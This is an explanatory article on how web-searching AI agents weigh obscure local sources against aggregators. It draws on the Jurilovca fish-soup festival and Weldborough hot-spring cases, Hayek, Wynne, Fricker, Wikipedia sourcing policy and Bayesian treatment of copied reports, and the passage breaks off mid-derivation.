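# How web-searching AI agents should weigh obscure local primary sources against mainstream aggregators

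## What choice does a searching agent face?

A research agent is a language model that runs its own web searches, reads some of the pages it finds and writes an answer with citations. People use them for small practical questions, such as whether a ferry runs on Sundays or whether a village festival is on this year. The web often has a relevant page by somebody close to the facts, on a plain site that few people visit. It also has pages on sites that collect information from elsewhere, and these pages tend to be more numerous, better designed and easier to find. When the two kinds of page disagree, the agent has to decide how much weight to give each, and neither is always right.

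A case from Romania in September 2026 shows most of the difficulty. Jurilovca is a rural commune in Tulcea county, on the edge of the Danube Delta. Its big event is a festival of *borș lipovenesc*, the sour fish soup of the Lipovans, a Russian-speaking minority in the region. The festival began in 2009 as a party for two hundred locals, and by 2023 the cooks were making 50,000 portions in 55 cauldrons, according to Népszava's *Bekamuzott a ChatGPT egy halászléfesztivált Dobrudzsában, tömegek utaztak oda hiába* (2026). There was no festival in 2026, but more than ten coaches and many private cars arrived for it on the weekend of 5–6 September, according to Sîrbu's *Sute de turiști, induși în eroare de AI* (2026), a report for the regional station Radio România Constanța.

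Most of what the press knows about the case comes from the mayor, Eugen Ion, who wrote an account on Facebook that *Peste 10 autocare pline turiști au ajuns la un festival* (Brumă, 2026) quotes at length. He wrote that travel agencies had been advertising trips to the festival on social media since early summer, with dates ranging from the end of August to the middle of September. None of them had phoned the town hall, which organises the event. When the town hall asked agencies to withdraw the offers, some apologised, some dropped the trips without a word, and a few claimed to know better than the organisers because of what they had found on the internet. Visitors told the mayor that they had checked with ChatGPT. The town hall then asked ChatGPT too, and it answered that the festival was on that weekend, 4–5 September.

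The reports establish that there was no festival, that people came for one, and that agencies had sold trips to it. According to the mayor, ChatGPT gave the town hall a wrong answer at least once. It is much less clear how many of the visitors relied on ChatGPT, since the evidence is the mayor's memory of what people told him.

The reports do not establish why ChatGPT answered as it did. Sîrbu's account of the town hall's test gives the question and the answer, but not the model version, whether it searched the web, or any page it drew on. Europa FM's *Tulcea* (2026) reports that the answer referred to 4–5 September 2025, the dates of the previous year's edition, which would mean the information was out of date. That may be right, but Sîrbu quotes the mayor as saying "this weekend", and the 2025 dates fell on a Thursday and a Friday, odd days for a village festival. Népszava's writer thought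 that the agencies' adverts had probably misled the model. PCWPlus.hu's *Rengeteg turista jelent meg egy, a ChatGPT által meghirdetett halfesztiválon* draws on the same article from the Hungarian-language site Transtelex, but omits the "probably" and presents the adverts as the cause.

It is also unclear what the town hall had published beforehand, and for a searching agent this may matter more than anything else in the story. Sîrbu opens by saying that the town hall had announced there would be no festival. Europa FM and Antena 3 CNN's *Sute de turiști s-au dus în weekend la un festival* (2026) reported the same, and the headline of ZIUA de Constanta's *Val de turiști păcăliți de agențiile de turism și de Inteligența Artificială* (2026) refers to a "cancelled" festival. But the mayor is quoted as saying, "We did NOT announce the festival, so it is NOT taking place." By that account, the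 town hall had said nothing, and people who followed its pages understood that there would be no festival. If so, there may have been no page for ChatGPT to find.

### Hundreds or thousands

The size of the crowd is a smaller question, but it shows how quickly a local fact changes once it is repeated elsewhere. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the case in its public monitor of AI incidents as *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania*. The entry's summary, labelled "AI generated", begins with "Thousands of tourists", but most Romanian headlines that gave a figure put it in the hundreds.

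Tescan (2026), in *Sute de oameni au ajuns în Jurilovca pentru un festival*, wrote "hundreds" on HotNews, a large national news site, at 16:13 on Sunday 6 September, but was relaying another outlet. Sîrbu had used "hundreds" at 14:57, the earliest timestamp on any of the reports named here, and several of the later reports share wording with earlier ones. Tanase (2026), in *ChatGPT i-a trimis la un festival care nu a avut loc!*, describes the coaches and cars in almost exactly Sîrbu's phrase. The headline of Obiectiv Vocea Brăilei's *Sute de turiști, păcăliți de ChatGPT* (2026) matches, word for word, the caption under a photograph at Antena 3 CNN. Either these outlets copied one another or they all used the same text, so five headlines with "hundreds" represent far fewer than five observations of the crowd.

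The word "thousands" traces to a separate source. Europa FM used it at 15:48 and credited a regional site, Dobrogea News, whose article has "thousands of people" in its web address. Dobrogea News must have published before 15:48, and may have done so before Sîrbu. It is unknown whether the OECD's software picked up the word from that article.

Both figures trace back to the mayor's Facebook post, which, as Sîrbu and Brumă quote it, gives no total. It mentions coaches and "countless" tourists in their own cars. Digi24's *Primarul din Jurilovca explică ce a făcut când s-a trezit cu turiștii* (2026), published late that evening and based on an interview with the mayor, comes closest to a count, with 10 to 15 coaches. Coaches commonly have fifty seats, so full ones would have brought 500 to 750 people. Reaching two thousand would also take 300 to 500 cars with three or four people in each. That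 is possible for an event this popular, but somebody would have had to count the cars, and the quoted post gives no such number. "Hundreds" seems the safer word, because "thousands" looks like an impression that was later reported as a figure.

The OECD summary differs from the mayor's account in other ways too. It attributes the problem to "ChatGPT and other AI systems", while the mayor's quoted words name only ChatGPT, and it omits the travel agencies, which had been selling the trips all summer. PCWPlus.hu says everyone went home with an empty stomach, but Digi24 reported, from the interview, that the visitors stayed in Jurilovca. The retellings are still useful, since they agree with the mayor on the main point, and somebody who reads only English might never have heard of the case without the OECD's entry. But an agent that took the details from them would get several wrong.

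### Local, obscure and primary

A local primary source is a page by a person or body with direct access to the fact, such as a town hall's notice about its own event. An aggregator is a site that compiles or rewrites information first published elsewhere, such as a listings site, a list article or a news digest. By this definition, the OECD entry is an aggregator's page, and so is the HotNews story, even though HotNews also does plenty of original reporting.

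Whether a source has direct access depends on the claim. The mayor knows first-hand whether the festival was on and what ChatGPT replied when he asked, but not why it replied that way, which OpenAI, as the operator of the service, is far better placed to find out. A travel agency's poster is first-hand evidence that the agency is selling a trip on a certain date. It is at best second-hand evidence that the festival will take place, and the agencies in Jurilovca had not phoned to check.

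Provenance is what a reader can establish about who produced a claim, when, and from what evidence. A source has low provenance if its author, date or evidence is hard to establish, whether or not it is accurate. An anonymous festival poster on social media has low provenance, and an unsigned, undated notice on a village website may too.

"Obscure", "local" and "primary" then describe three different things: how many people know a page, where its author is, and whether the author has direct access to the fact. Jurilovca's town hall would have all of them at once, which makes it easy to treat any one as a sign of the others. But each occurs alone:

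- A travel blog with a dozen readers, written in another country, that copies its festival dates from a listings site is obscure. It is neither local nor primary.
- Radio România Constanța's report on Jurilovca is local, in the sense that a station from the same corner of Romania published it. The station is well known there, and for whether the festival was on, its report passes along what the mayor wrote.
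- OpenAI's published notes on changes to ChatGPT are primary for what OpenAI changed. They belong to no particular place and have a huge readership.

The blog is the most worrying source because it has the homemade look that people associate with inside knowledge but contains no information that the listings site lacked.

### From the question to the citation

A language model on its own answers from patterns it learned in training, which stops at some date. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software first retrieves documents that seem relevant to the question, by matching words or by comparing numerical representations of meaning. It then adds passages from them to the model's input alongside the question, and the model writes its answer from that text. In a basic RAG system, retrieval happens once and the model doesn't choose the documents. A research agent can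 read a page, identify missing information and search again, which gives it some control over its sources.

RAG can supply fresh information, but it doesn't ensure that the information is true. A model that accurately summarises three travel adverts will repeat their mistake. This is partly why the missing details of the Jurilovca test matter. If ChatGPT answered from memory, it may have assumed that an annual festival was on again, and a search might have helped. If it searched and found the agencies' offers, the search led it to the wrong answer.

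An agent can miss a local page at any stage of its work, starting with the query. "Jurilovca fish soup festival 2026 dates" presupposes a festival and favours pages with dates, which a notice that there will be no festival may not include. The query is also in English, while the town hall publishes in Romanian. Even in Romanian, the name varies. Most outlets called the event the festival of *borș lipovenesc*, but Europa FM's headline used *borș de pește* ("fish soup").

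Then a search engine ranks the results. Engines differ, but they generally favor pages that match the query closely and that other sites link to, and few sites link to a village website. Local businesses are aware of the problem. Sîrbu (2026), in *Turismul din Delta Dunării, în era AI*, reported that seven weeks after the festival that did not take place, people who offer rooms, meals or boat trips in the Delta could attend a free online workshop on becoming easier to find for tourists who plan holidays with ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Such training may well help a guesthouse, but it would equally help an agency that lists a wrong date.

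The agent usually sees only a title, an address and a line or two of text for each result, and it opens a few of the results. A page titled "Festival 2026: dates, programme, transport" looks more like the answer than one titled "Notice" or "Home", so the agent may never read the page with the vaguer title.

An agent can open the right page and still be unable to read it. The mayor of Jurilovca wrote on Facebook, which hides many posts from anyone who has not logged in. Small councils also often publish scanned documents and posters as images, from which a tool that extracts only text gets nothing. An agent can also mistake a page about last year's edition for one about this year's if the page gives the day and month but not the year. If Europa FM's explanation is correct, something similar went wrong here.

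Suppose the agent has read every relevant page, and three agencies say the festival is going ahead while the mayor says it is not. Counting sources gives the wrong answer, three to one. Comparing the agencies' dates would show that they differ by a fortnight or more, which is hard to explain if any of them had asked the organiser. Whether an agent makes that comparison depends partly on which kinds of source the model prefers, and researchers have begun to measure those preferences.

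The agent's last choice is which source to cite, and it may leave out a local source even after accepting what that source says. The agent reads the mayor's words in a HotNews article and cites HotNews. The answer is correct, but the reader cannot see that this citation and a second one to România TV both trace back to a single Facebook post. Audits of AI search tools count which sites the tools cite, so they would record this as a success for national media.

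All this assumes that the local page exists. During the weekend itself, the mayor sensibly urged people to check the official source, but by his own account anyone who had looked in August would have found no announcement. He takes that to mean there was no festival. The inference is sound on 4 September, because the organiser of an event that feeds tens of thousands would surely have announced it by then. The lack of an announcement would be weak evidence in June, or if the agent had checked the town hall's website while the town hall was posting on Facebook. An agent working on the question that week would have had to choose between giving a definite date, backed by several travel agencies, and giving the much less satisfying reply that the organiser had announced nothing and the user should phone the town hall before booking a coach.

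## When is a local source better placed to know than an aggregator?

The advice to phone the town hall was good for anyone considering the Jurilovca festival, because the town hall organises it. But the town hall is one of the worst sources on whether Jurilovca's fish soup is the best in the Delta.

Source reliability is how often a source is right about a given kind of claim, so a single score for a whole website can be misleading. Imagine a listings site that is right about the opening hours of 95% of the museums it lists, because museums send it updates, but right about the dates of only 50% of village festivals, because nobody sends it updates about those. If it lists 900 museums and 100 festivals, it is right about 90% of the time overall, but that figure is a poor guide to whether a festival date is correct.

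Four questions help in deciding how far to trust a source on a particular claim:

- Could the source observe the fact, or does it depend on somebody else who could?
- If the fact needs interpreting, is the source competent to interpret it?
- Does the source gain if people believe something false?
- Is the page current enough for a claim of this kind?

A parish council's notice of its next meeting does well on most of them. The council sets the date itself, so it has little to observe and nothing to interpret. It might conceivably want a low turnout for an awkward planning decision, but a false date would confuse its own members as much as the public. The main weakness is that the page may be out of date. A small council may post a calendar online in January, then move a meeting in May and announce the change only on the noticeboard outside the hall. A listings site that copied the calendar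 has the same wrong date, and may keep it after the clerk has corrected the original. Occasionally the listings site will be more current, for example if the clerk emails it the changes but has lost the password to the council's website.

A hotel's own page is usually the best source for breakfast times, the number of rooms and whether there is a lift, because the owner sees these things every day and would hear complaints about any mistake. The page is less reliable on whether the hotel is quiet, comfortable or good value, because the owner profits from praise and has probably never stayed there as a guest. But if the page admits a drawback, such as church bells from six in the morning, the admission is probably true, because it puts guests off booking. On quality, a listings site may well do better if it carries reviews by many guests who have also stayed elsewhere. Each guest saw only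 one room for a night or two, but together they can compare the hotel with others in a way the owner cannot. The site may take a commission, and some of the reviews may be fake, but its operator usually has less to gain than the owner from overrating one particular hotel.

A resident who writes that the factory is making the street ill is claiming at least that several neighbours have fallen ill since it opened and that the factory is the cause. The resident may know about the illnesses before any doctor does, because the neighbours see different doctors. But the resident can't identify the cause by observation alone, because that requires knowing how many cases a street of that size would have by chance, how common the illness is near similar factories, and what people breathed or drank, perhaps decades ago. The resident may also have a reason to exaggerate the problem, such as seeking compensation,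 or to play it down, such as trying to sell a house. A listings site that ranks towns by pollution is no better placed, because its writers haven't met the neighbours and usually haven't done the statistics. A cancer registry is also a compiled source, but it might be better placed because it collects diagnoses consistently across a whole region, as the comparison requires.

### The man on the spot

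The best-known argument for local knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary facts are scattered among many people in pieces that often contradict each other. He contrasted scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, one person knows of a machine standing idle, and another makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Hayek thought practically everyone has some knowledge of this kind that gives them an advantage over everyone else.

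Hayek criticized statistics for lumping together things that differ in place or quality, when a decision may depend on exactly those differences. His criticism applies quite well to listings sites. For example, a site may list a ferry using a template that has a field for opening hours but nowhere to say that the ferry doesn't run in a north wind. Hayek also argued that local knowledge is valuable because things change, since old plans work well enough while everything stays the same. Similarly, a copied timetable is fine until the ferry company changes the original.

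Hayek accepted that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed for scientific knowledge, although somebody still has to choose them. He also argued that the "man on the spot" cannot decide well from local facts alone. That person needs information about the rest of the economy, which Hayek thought prices supply. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people who use tin use less of it, whether or not they know what caused the shortage. The web has no comparable mechanism, so when a ferry company changes its timetable, no signal reaches the pages that copied the old one.

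A bigger gap between Hayek's argument and the searching agent's problem is that he was writing about who should make decisions, while the agent has to work out whom to believe. People use their local knowledge because they profit from it, and some profit only as long as others lack it. Hayek's arbitrageur, for example, buys where a price is low and sells where it is high, and has good reason not to publish the difference. The essay gives good reason to expect that somebody nearby knows the fact, but much less reason to expect that they have put it on a web page, or that they were honest if they did.

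### Sheep, caesium and Sellafield

Hayek argued from general principles. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, examines an actual conflict between local and expert knowledge in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the Cumbrian hills, and Wynne's team interviewed sheep farmers there about the official advice that followed.

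At first, scientists and politicians dismissed the effects of the fallout as negligible. On 13 May, however, the agriculture ministry found Cumbrian lamb with 50% more radioactive caesium than the legal action level, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, a later account. On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks. Scientists expected caesium levels to fall in that time, but they did not, and the government extended the ban indefinitely over a smaller area. When Wynne wrote, about 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions.

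The forecast had failed because it came from studies of alkaline clay, where caesium binds to the soil and plants cannot take it up. A lamb that grazes there is contaminated only once. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so it kept cycling between the soil, the grass and the lambs.

Farmers corrected the scientists about sheep. In one experiment, scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on several plots at different concentrations and fenced sheep in on each plot to compare the results. Farmers pointed out that their sheep were used to roaming open hillside and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. By Wynne's account, the scientists ignored this and later quietly abandoned the work for the reasons the farmers had given. Farmers were also advised to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but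 hill farms have so little of it that the flock would have stripped it within days. One official mentioned straw as feed, and a farmer told the interviewers he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at straw.

These were all claims about sheep, grass and farm work, which the farmers had observed all their lives and were trained to interpret. The most damaging mistake concerned soil chemistry, and nothing in Wynne's account suggests that the farmers noticed it. Some ecologists told him afterwards that they had known how long the contamination would last and had warned the government, which ignored them. If so, the ecologists were a better source on that point than either the farmers or the ministry.

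The farmers had less evidence about where the caesium came from. Many suspected Sellafield, a nuclear complex on the nearby coast. A reactor fire there had released caesium in 1957, and officials had kept much about the fire secret. The farms still under restriction formed a crescent around the site, and one farmer observed that steam from its cooling towers met the hills just where the readings were highest. The scientists could measure the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, which nobody could see by looking at a hillside. Caesium-134 decays much faster, so old material contains relatively little of it. The ratio was about ten to one in a typical Sellafield sample and about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout. For at least a year scientists maintained that this ruled out Sellafield as the source.

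Later they admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had been right to doubt such a confident claim, and partly right about Sellafield, but they had no way to work out the proportions. The ministry may not have been much better off. When farmers asked for measurements taken on the hilltops before Chernobyl, it sent some from the coastal lowlands but none from the hills.

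Some farmers gave a simpler reason for disbelieving the isotope evidence: the same scientists had been wrong about the three weeks. That failed forecast was about soil, so it gave little reason to doubt that a laboratory could measure isotopes. But it was a reason to suspect that the scientists claimed certainty too readily, and that suspicion turned out to be fair.

Cumbria also has a real example of the resident who blames illness on a local plant. In the early 1980s, people alleged that childhood leukaemia was unusually common near Sellafield. An official inquiry confirmed the excess but left the cause open. One farmer told Wynne's team that the clusters around such places were "no coincidence", which went further than the inquiry could. But the plant's operators had misled the inquiry, deliberately or not, about past discharges. The inquiry was less involved in the dispute than the farmers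 were, but it still depended on one of the parties for its facts.

Wynne wanted to explain why farmers trusted or distrusted scientists, and he did not count how often either group was right. His examples cannot give a rate, because interviews tend to preserve the occasions when people turned out to be right. According to *Woolly thinking in the field*, a critical Times Higher Education review of a book containing his study, the book's interviews showed that local people had great difficulty understanding the science and rarely knew where to find reliable information. They could have had these difficulties and still been right about the fence.

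### Credit withheld

Wynne thought the scientists overlooked the farmers' expertise partly because farmers had learned it by apprenticeship and word of mouth, and nobody had written it down in the standardised form that scientists expected.

A related failure is what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, in which a hearer's prejudice leads them to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves (*Testimonial Injustice*, 2007). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains that in the central cases the prejudice concerns the speaker's social identity. Fricker's best-known example is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. A white jury disbelieves him despite the evidence, which wrongs him and also leads the jury to a false conclusion.

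A research agent could do something similar by marking down a page for its dialect, spelling or country of origin, when none of these makes its claims less likely to be true. The pages marked down would often belong to people with the least money for web design and proofreading. This would be a mistake according to both Hayek's argument and Wynne's, and on Fricker's account it would also be unfair to the person who wrote the page.

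But the account doesn't establish how much credibility a speaker deserves, and an agent needs to know that before it can tell whether it is giving too little. An agent should trust an undated notice somewhat less if undated notices are more often out of date, whoever wrote them. It should also be more cautious about a hotel owner's praise of his own hotel. Mistreatment doesn't make a person better informed, either. The farmers had good reason to resent how officials treated them, but their resentment did not help anyone distinguish Chernobyl's caesium from Sellafield's. After correcting for unfair distrust, an agent still has to ask what the writer could see and understand.

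### What a good compiler adds

Historians have long had to weigh accounts by people who were present against accounts by people who wrote later. Their methods, called source criticism, owe a good deal to the German historian Leopold von Ranke, who published a separate volume examining his sources alongside his first history in 1824. A historian asks when a document was written, who wrote it, what earlier material the writer used, and what the writer wanted readers to think. Other things being equal, historians give more weight to a document that is closer to the event.

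Compilers often have advantages that local witnesses lack. They can compare accounts that no single witness has seen together, and they can be less involved in the dispute. A soldier's letter home, for example, describes the part of the battle he could see, and a memoir he writes thirty years later may owe as much to books he has read since as to his memory. A historian with forty letters from both sides can work out things that no soldier on the field knew, such as which regiment retreated first, provided that the letter writers did not copy one another. The historian also has less at stake than the general who lost.

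Editing and correction also make a source more reliable. Under the 2024 wording of Wikipedia's verifiability policy, a source is more reliable the more scrutiny its publisher gives to facts, legal issues and arguments. A newspaper with several editors has more chances to catch a wrong date than a village website run by one volunteer, and more readers to complain if the error is published.

Wikipedia's no original research policy describes primary sources as original materials close to an event, often by people directly involved. Editors may use them, with care, for plain statements of fact that any educated person could check against the source. For any interpretation they need a secondary source, one at least a step removed from the event, because primary sources are easy to misuse and the encyclopedia should not publish its editors' own novel interpretations. The rule therefore mostly limits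 how editors interpret a source. It suits the residents' accounts of illness, which need a great deal of interpreting, but matters little for the date of a council meeting.

The policy applies these labels to each claim separately. A military historian's book on the Second World War is a secondary source on the war as a whole and a primary source on the author's own service in it.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy is stricter about self-published pages, because anyone can make a website and claim to be an expert, and nobody independent has checked what it contains. It adds that if the information is suitable for the encyclopedia, somebody else has probably published it in an independent, reliable source. This approach works well for an encyclopedia, which can leave out anything that nobody has written about, but it often fails for a research agent. No newspaper will publish the date of most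 parish council meetings, so the council's own page may be the only source.

Wikipedia therefore allows self-published pages as sources about their own authors, on five conditions. The material must be neither unduly self-serving nor an exceptional claim. It must not make claims about third parties, or about events not directly related to the source. There must be no reasonable doubt that it is authentic, and the article must not rest mainly on such material. An editor could cite a hotel's website for its number of rooms, but probably not for a claim that the hotel is charming. The conditions cover self-interest and, roughly, access to the facts. They also cover authenticity, which the four questions depend on, because what the council could observe is irrelevant if somebody else wrote the page in its name. They do not cover whether the page is current, which an agent also needs to check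 when answering a question about tonight.

Only some compilers do the work that produces these advantages. A listings site that phones organisers before publishing their dates has earned some trust on dates. A site that fills its pages by software, with nobody checking them, has done nothing to make them more reliable than the sources it copies.

### The hot springs of Weldborough

In July 2025 an article on the website of Tasmania Tours, a tour seller, recommended the "Weldborough Hot Springs" among seven hot-spring experiences for 2026. Weldborough has never had hot springs, as Saueurs reported for Euronews in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring*. It is a former tin-mining town in north-east Tasmania, and The New Daily's *Tourists flock to Tasmanian hot springs, only to find an AI hallucination* gives its permanent population as 33.

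Kristy Probert, who owns the Weldborough Hotel, began to get calls about the springs in September. She was soon getting about five calls and two or three visitors a day, according to the CNN report *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* (Ralphs, 2026). Saueurs adds that a group of 24 drivers from the mainland had made a detour to bathe. Probert offered free beer to anyone who found the springs. She told CNN that the local river is freezing and that prospectors wear wetsuits to look for sapphires and tin in it. She eventually traced the claim to the tour seller's website, according to We Are Explorers, an outdoor travel site.

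The company's owner, Scott Hennessey, said he had outsourced marketing to a third party that used AI. He normally reviewed each post, but this one went online while he was abroad. He said the company was competing with bigger firms and needed a constant supply of new content that it could not write on its own. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, classifies the case as unintentional. Probert telephoned him, and according to Your Mileage May Vary's *AI Invented a Hot Spring. Tourists Actually Went Looking for It*, her hotel then confirmed on Facebook that he was "not a bot".

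Probert was an excellent source on this point. It is normally hard to observe that something does not exist, but someone tending bar in a town of 33 people would be unlikely to miss hot springs popular with hikers. She needed no geological training to know about them, and hot springs seldom appear or vanish from one season to the next. Her denial also went against her own interest, since people who believed in the springs would bring the bar more customers. Nobody at the tour company had observed anything. The company gained from having more pages, whether or not they were true, and the "2026" in the headline made the article look current even though nobody had checked it.

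The article's professional appearance did not help a reader tell whether the springs existed. A feature of a page is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. When a writer and a photographer had to travel to produce a brochure, an attractive picture of a spring at least suggested that somebody had been to one. Software can produce a pleasant description and an attractive picture as easily for an imaginary spring as for a real one. The polish was some evidence that a real business was behind the website, which was true.

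The accurate parts of the article may have made its errors more convincing. It also listed Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs, in the south of the island. The Tasmania Parks and Wildlife Service's *Cave tours in Newdegate Cave, Hastings Caves State Reserve* confirms that the attraction exists and has a thermal pool that visitors can use without booking. A careful reader who checked that entry would have had more confidence in the others. But Hastings is well documented, so an AI system has plenty of text to draw on. Its accuracy there is weak evidence of how it will do on a place that hardly anyone has written about.

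The article's content offered better clues than its design. It listed Liawenee as a hot-spring experience while describing it as the coldest place in Australia. According to the news app Newswav, the article gave no directions to the Weldborough springs, so visitors had to ask at local businesses. A place that hikers love should also appear on maps, in walking guides and in hikers' photographs. The springs would have rightly raised suspicion under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, which treats a surprising claim as a warning sign if several mainstream sources have not covered it.

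An agent would have needed such clues, because for months it probably couldn't have found Probert's answer online. A publican has no reason to announce that there are no hot springs until strangers start asking for them. Anne Hardy, a tourism academic whom CNN interviewed about the case, advised travellers to check AI suggestions with guidebooks, travel agents, review sites and their hosts. Asking the host would have settled the question quickly, but asking a travel company might not have, since a travel company had originally published the claim.

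CNN's own report is another example of how a source's reliability on one claim can be a poor guide to its reliability on the next. Ralphs interviewed the publican about the springs, and the report is sound on that subject. But a photo caption describes the Weldborough Hotel as 250 years old, which would mean it opened in about 1776, a quarter of a century before the British settled Tasmania.

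## How should agreeing and conflicting reports be combined?

Even an agent that knew how far to trust every source on a claim would still have to combine their reports. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. The rule is simplest with odds. Odds of 4 to 1 in favour of an event mean a probability of 80%, since the event happens four times for every time it does not. In this form the rule is:

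odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

A report's likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by the probability of the report if the claim is false. A ratio of 3 triples the odds that the claim is true, a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio below 1 reduces them.

A source can have a good record and still have a likelihood ratio of 1. If 80% of annual festivals take place each year, a site that lists them all without checking is right 80% of the time. But it would list a festival whether or not it was taking place, so the listing is no evidence that it is.

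When several sources report on the same claim, an agent can multiply their likelihood ratios if the sources are independent. Two sources are independent if, given the truth of the matter, an error by one does not make the same error by the other more likely. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, a paper on the probability theory of testimony, says that such a source may be inaccurate, but "its report is not affected by what other sources have to report". Independent sources may still agree most of the time, because the same facts influence all of them.

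### Six listings and a notice

Suppose a village festival takes place four years out of five, so the prior odds are 4 to 1. (All the numbers here are invented.) Six listings sites give a date for this year. Each site lists the festival with probability 0.9 if it is on and 0.3 if it is off, since some sites carry over last year's entry. The likelihood ratio for each listing is therefore 3.

The agent also finds a town hall notice that the festival is off. If the festival is off, the probability of such a notice is 0.6, because small councils don't always announce that an event won't happen. Jurilovca's council didn't, according to the mayor. If the festival is on, the probability is 0.005, which allows for a clerk uploading the wrong file. The notice is therefore 120 times as probable if the festival is off.

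If the six sites are independent, the odds that the festival will take place are 4 × 3⁶ ÷ 120, or about 24 to 1, which is a 96% chance. If all six copied one calendar, they count as one report. The same seven pages then give odds of 4 × 3 ÷ 120, or 1 to 10, which is a 9% chance.

Real listings sites probably fall somewhere between pure copying and full independence. Suppose that each of the five later sites copies the first with probability 0.8 and is otherwise independent. When the first site lists the festival, a later one also lists it with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 if the festival is on, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 if it is off. Each later listing then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.14 instead of 3. Together, the five multiply the odds by about 1.9, less than a single independent listing would. The chance of a festival is then about 16%.

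So far the agent has assumed that the town hall wrote the notice. If the agent also allows a 0.05 chance that a fake notice appears, whether or not the festival is on, the probability of finding a notice changes. It rises from 0.6 to 0.65 if the festival is off, and from 0.005 to 0.055 if it is on. A notice is then only about 12 times as probable if the festival is off as if it is on, down from 120 times. With six pure copies, the probability that the festival is on returns to almost exactly 50%.

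A 5% chance of a fake matters this much because genuine cancellation notices are rare too. After reading the copied listings, the agent should put the chance that the festival is off at 1 in 13, and the town hall announces only 60% of cancellations. A genuine notice was therefore about as improbable as a fake one, so an agent that finds a notice should consider the two equally likely.

The chance that the festival takes place, under each set of assumptions, is:

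| How the six sites got their dates | Notice certainly genuine | 0.05 chance of a fake |
|---|---|---|
| Each found out independently | 96% | 99.6% |
| Each later site copied the first with probability 0.8 | 16% | 66% |
| All copied one calendar | 9% | 50% |

With these numbers, looking for more listings could be a poor use of the agent's time, because six more copies of the calendar would change nothing. Discovering that the first six are copies lowers the chance from 96% to 9%. Checking who posted the notice can matter nearly as much. For instance, confirming that the notice is on the town hall's official website might cut the chance of a fake from 0.05 to 0.001, which would lower the 50% in the table to 11%.

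Enough independent sites can still outweigh the town hall's notice. If the notice is certainly genuine, three such sites would bring the chance of a festival to 47%, and four would bring it to 73%. So if four sites each confirmed the date with a different stallholder, the agent should suspect that the clerk made a mistake.

The calculation also depends on the agent having seen every site that might have listed the festival, but searches tend to miss sites that don't list it. Suppose six of twenty independent listings sites include the festival. The expected number is six if the festival is off (0.3 × 20) and about eighteen if it is on, so six listings are strong evidence that it is off. An agent that counted only the six listings it found would mistake them for strong evidence that the festival is on.

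### Recognising a copy

Hahn (2023) points out in *Individuals, Collectives, and Individuals in Collectives* that three reports of a bear in the neighbourhood should affect a listener differently if three people each saw it than if all three are repeating what a fourth person told them. A listener who treats the repeated reports as separate sightings counts the same evidence more than once. Someone who hears "John said he saw a bear" twice can easily recognise the repetition, but a second report that "someone saw a bear" might be a new sighting. Likewise, listings that share an odd phrase or a misspelt street name probably have a common origin, but a shared date alone is very weak evidence of one.

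Hahn also simulated a network of ten people who each start with one piece of information and, in every round, pass everything they hold to their contacts. By the second round, each person receives their own information back. To remove all the duplicates, they would have to know the whole network and the origin of every item, which people in real networks never do. Hahn concludes that they can at best undo some of the duplication. The web has similar loops. A town's visitor page may take its festival dates from a listings site that took them from the town hall a year earlier. An agent can seldom establish exactly who copied whom, so an estimate such as the 0.8 above is usually more sensible than assuming either full independence or pure copying.

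Sources can also share an error without copying each other. Two travel sites that write articles with the same language model might both invent the same hot spring. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, tested how people respond when sources share a background. They told 100 participants that the UK stock market has historically had a 5% chance of crashing in any six-month period, then showed them three economists who each predicted a crash. When participants learned that all three had studied at the same school and used the same models, their belief in the crash fell, and it fell further among those who read that the school had a reputation for sloppy teaching. In a parallel scenario, biologists predicted growth in Norway's salmon population, which participants had thought likely from the start, and belief fell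 only among those who read that the school was bad. This seems roughly right, since experts from a good school are less likely to share a serious mistake.

A copied report can still add evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued against settling disagreements between experts by counting how many hold each view. He relied on the principle that an opinion adds nothing if it is not independent of one already counted. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting is often a bad idea, but replies that the principle is not true in general. Selective copying seems to support Coady. Suppose an editor copies a calendar but deletes any event that she has heard is cancelled. She is then somewhat more likely to list a festival if it is on than if it is cancelled, so her entry is some evidence that it is on, whereas an entry from a program that copies the whole calendar adds none.

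Two agents that agree on everything else can move in opposite directions if they disagree about copying. In the festival example, both would start at 80%, but one would end at 96% and the other at 9%. *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence* describes an experiment with a similar result. When people received conflicting testimony from two groups of sources, their beliefs could move apart if they disagreed about which group's members were more independent.

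### Judging a source by what it reports

In the festival example, the agent knew in advance how often each kind of source was right. An agent that finds an unfamiliar page has no such figures, and may judge the page partly by whether its claims are plausible. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) gave a mathematical model of this in their book *Bayesian Epistemology*. In the model, a source is either perfectly reliable or random. Let *r* be the probability that it is reliable, *h* the prior probability of the claim, and *a* the probability that a random source would make this claim whatever the truth. After the source makes the claim:

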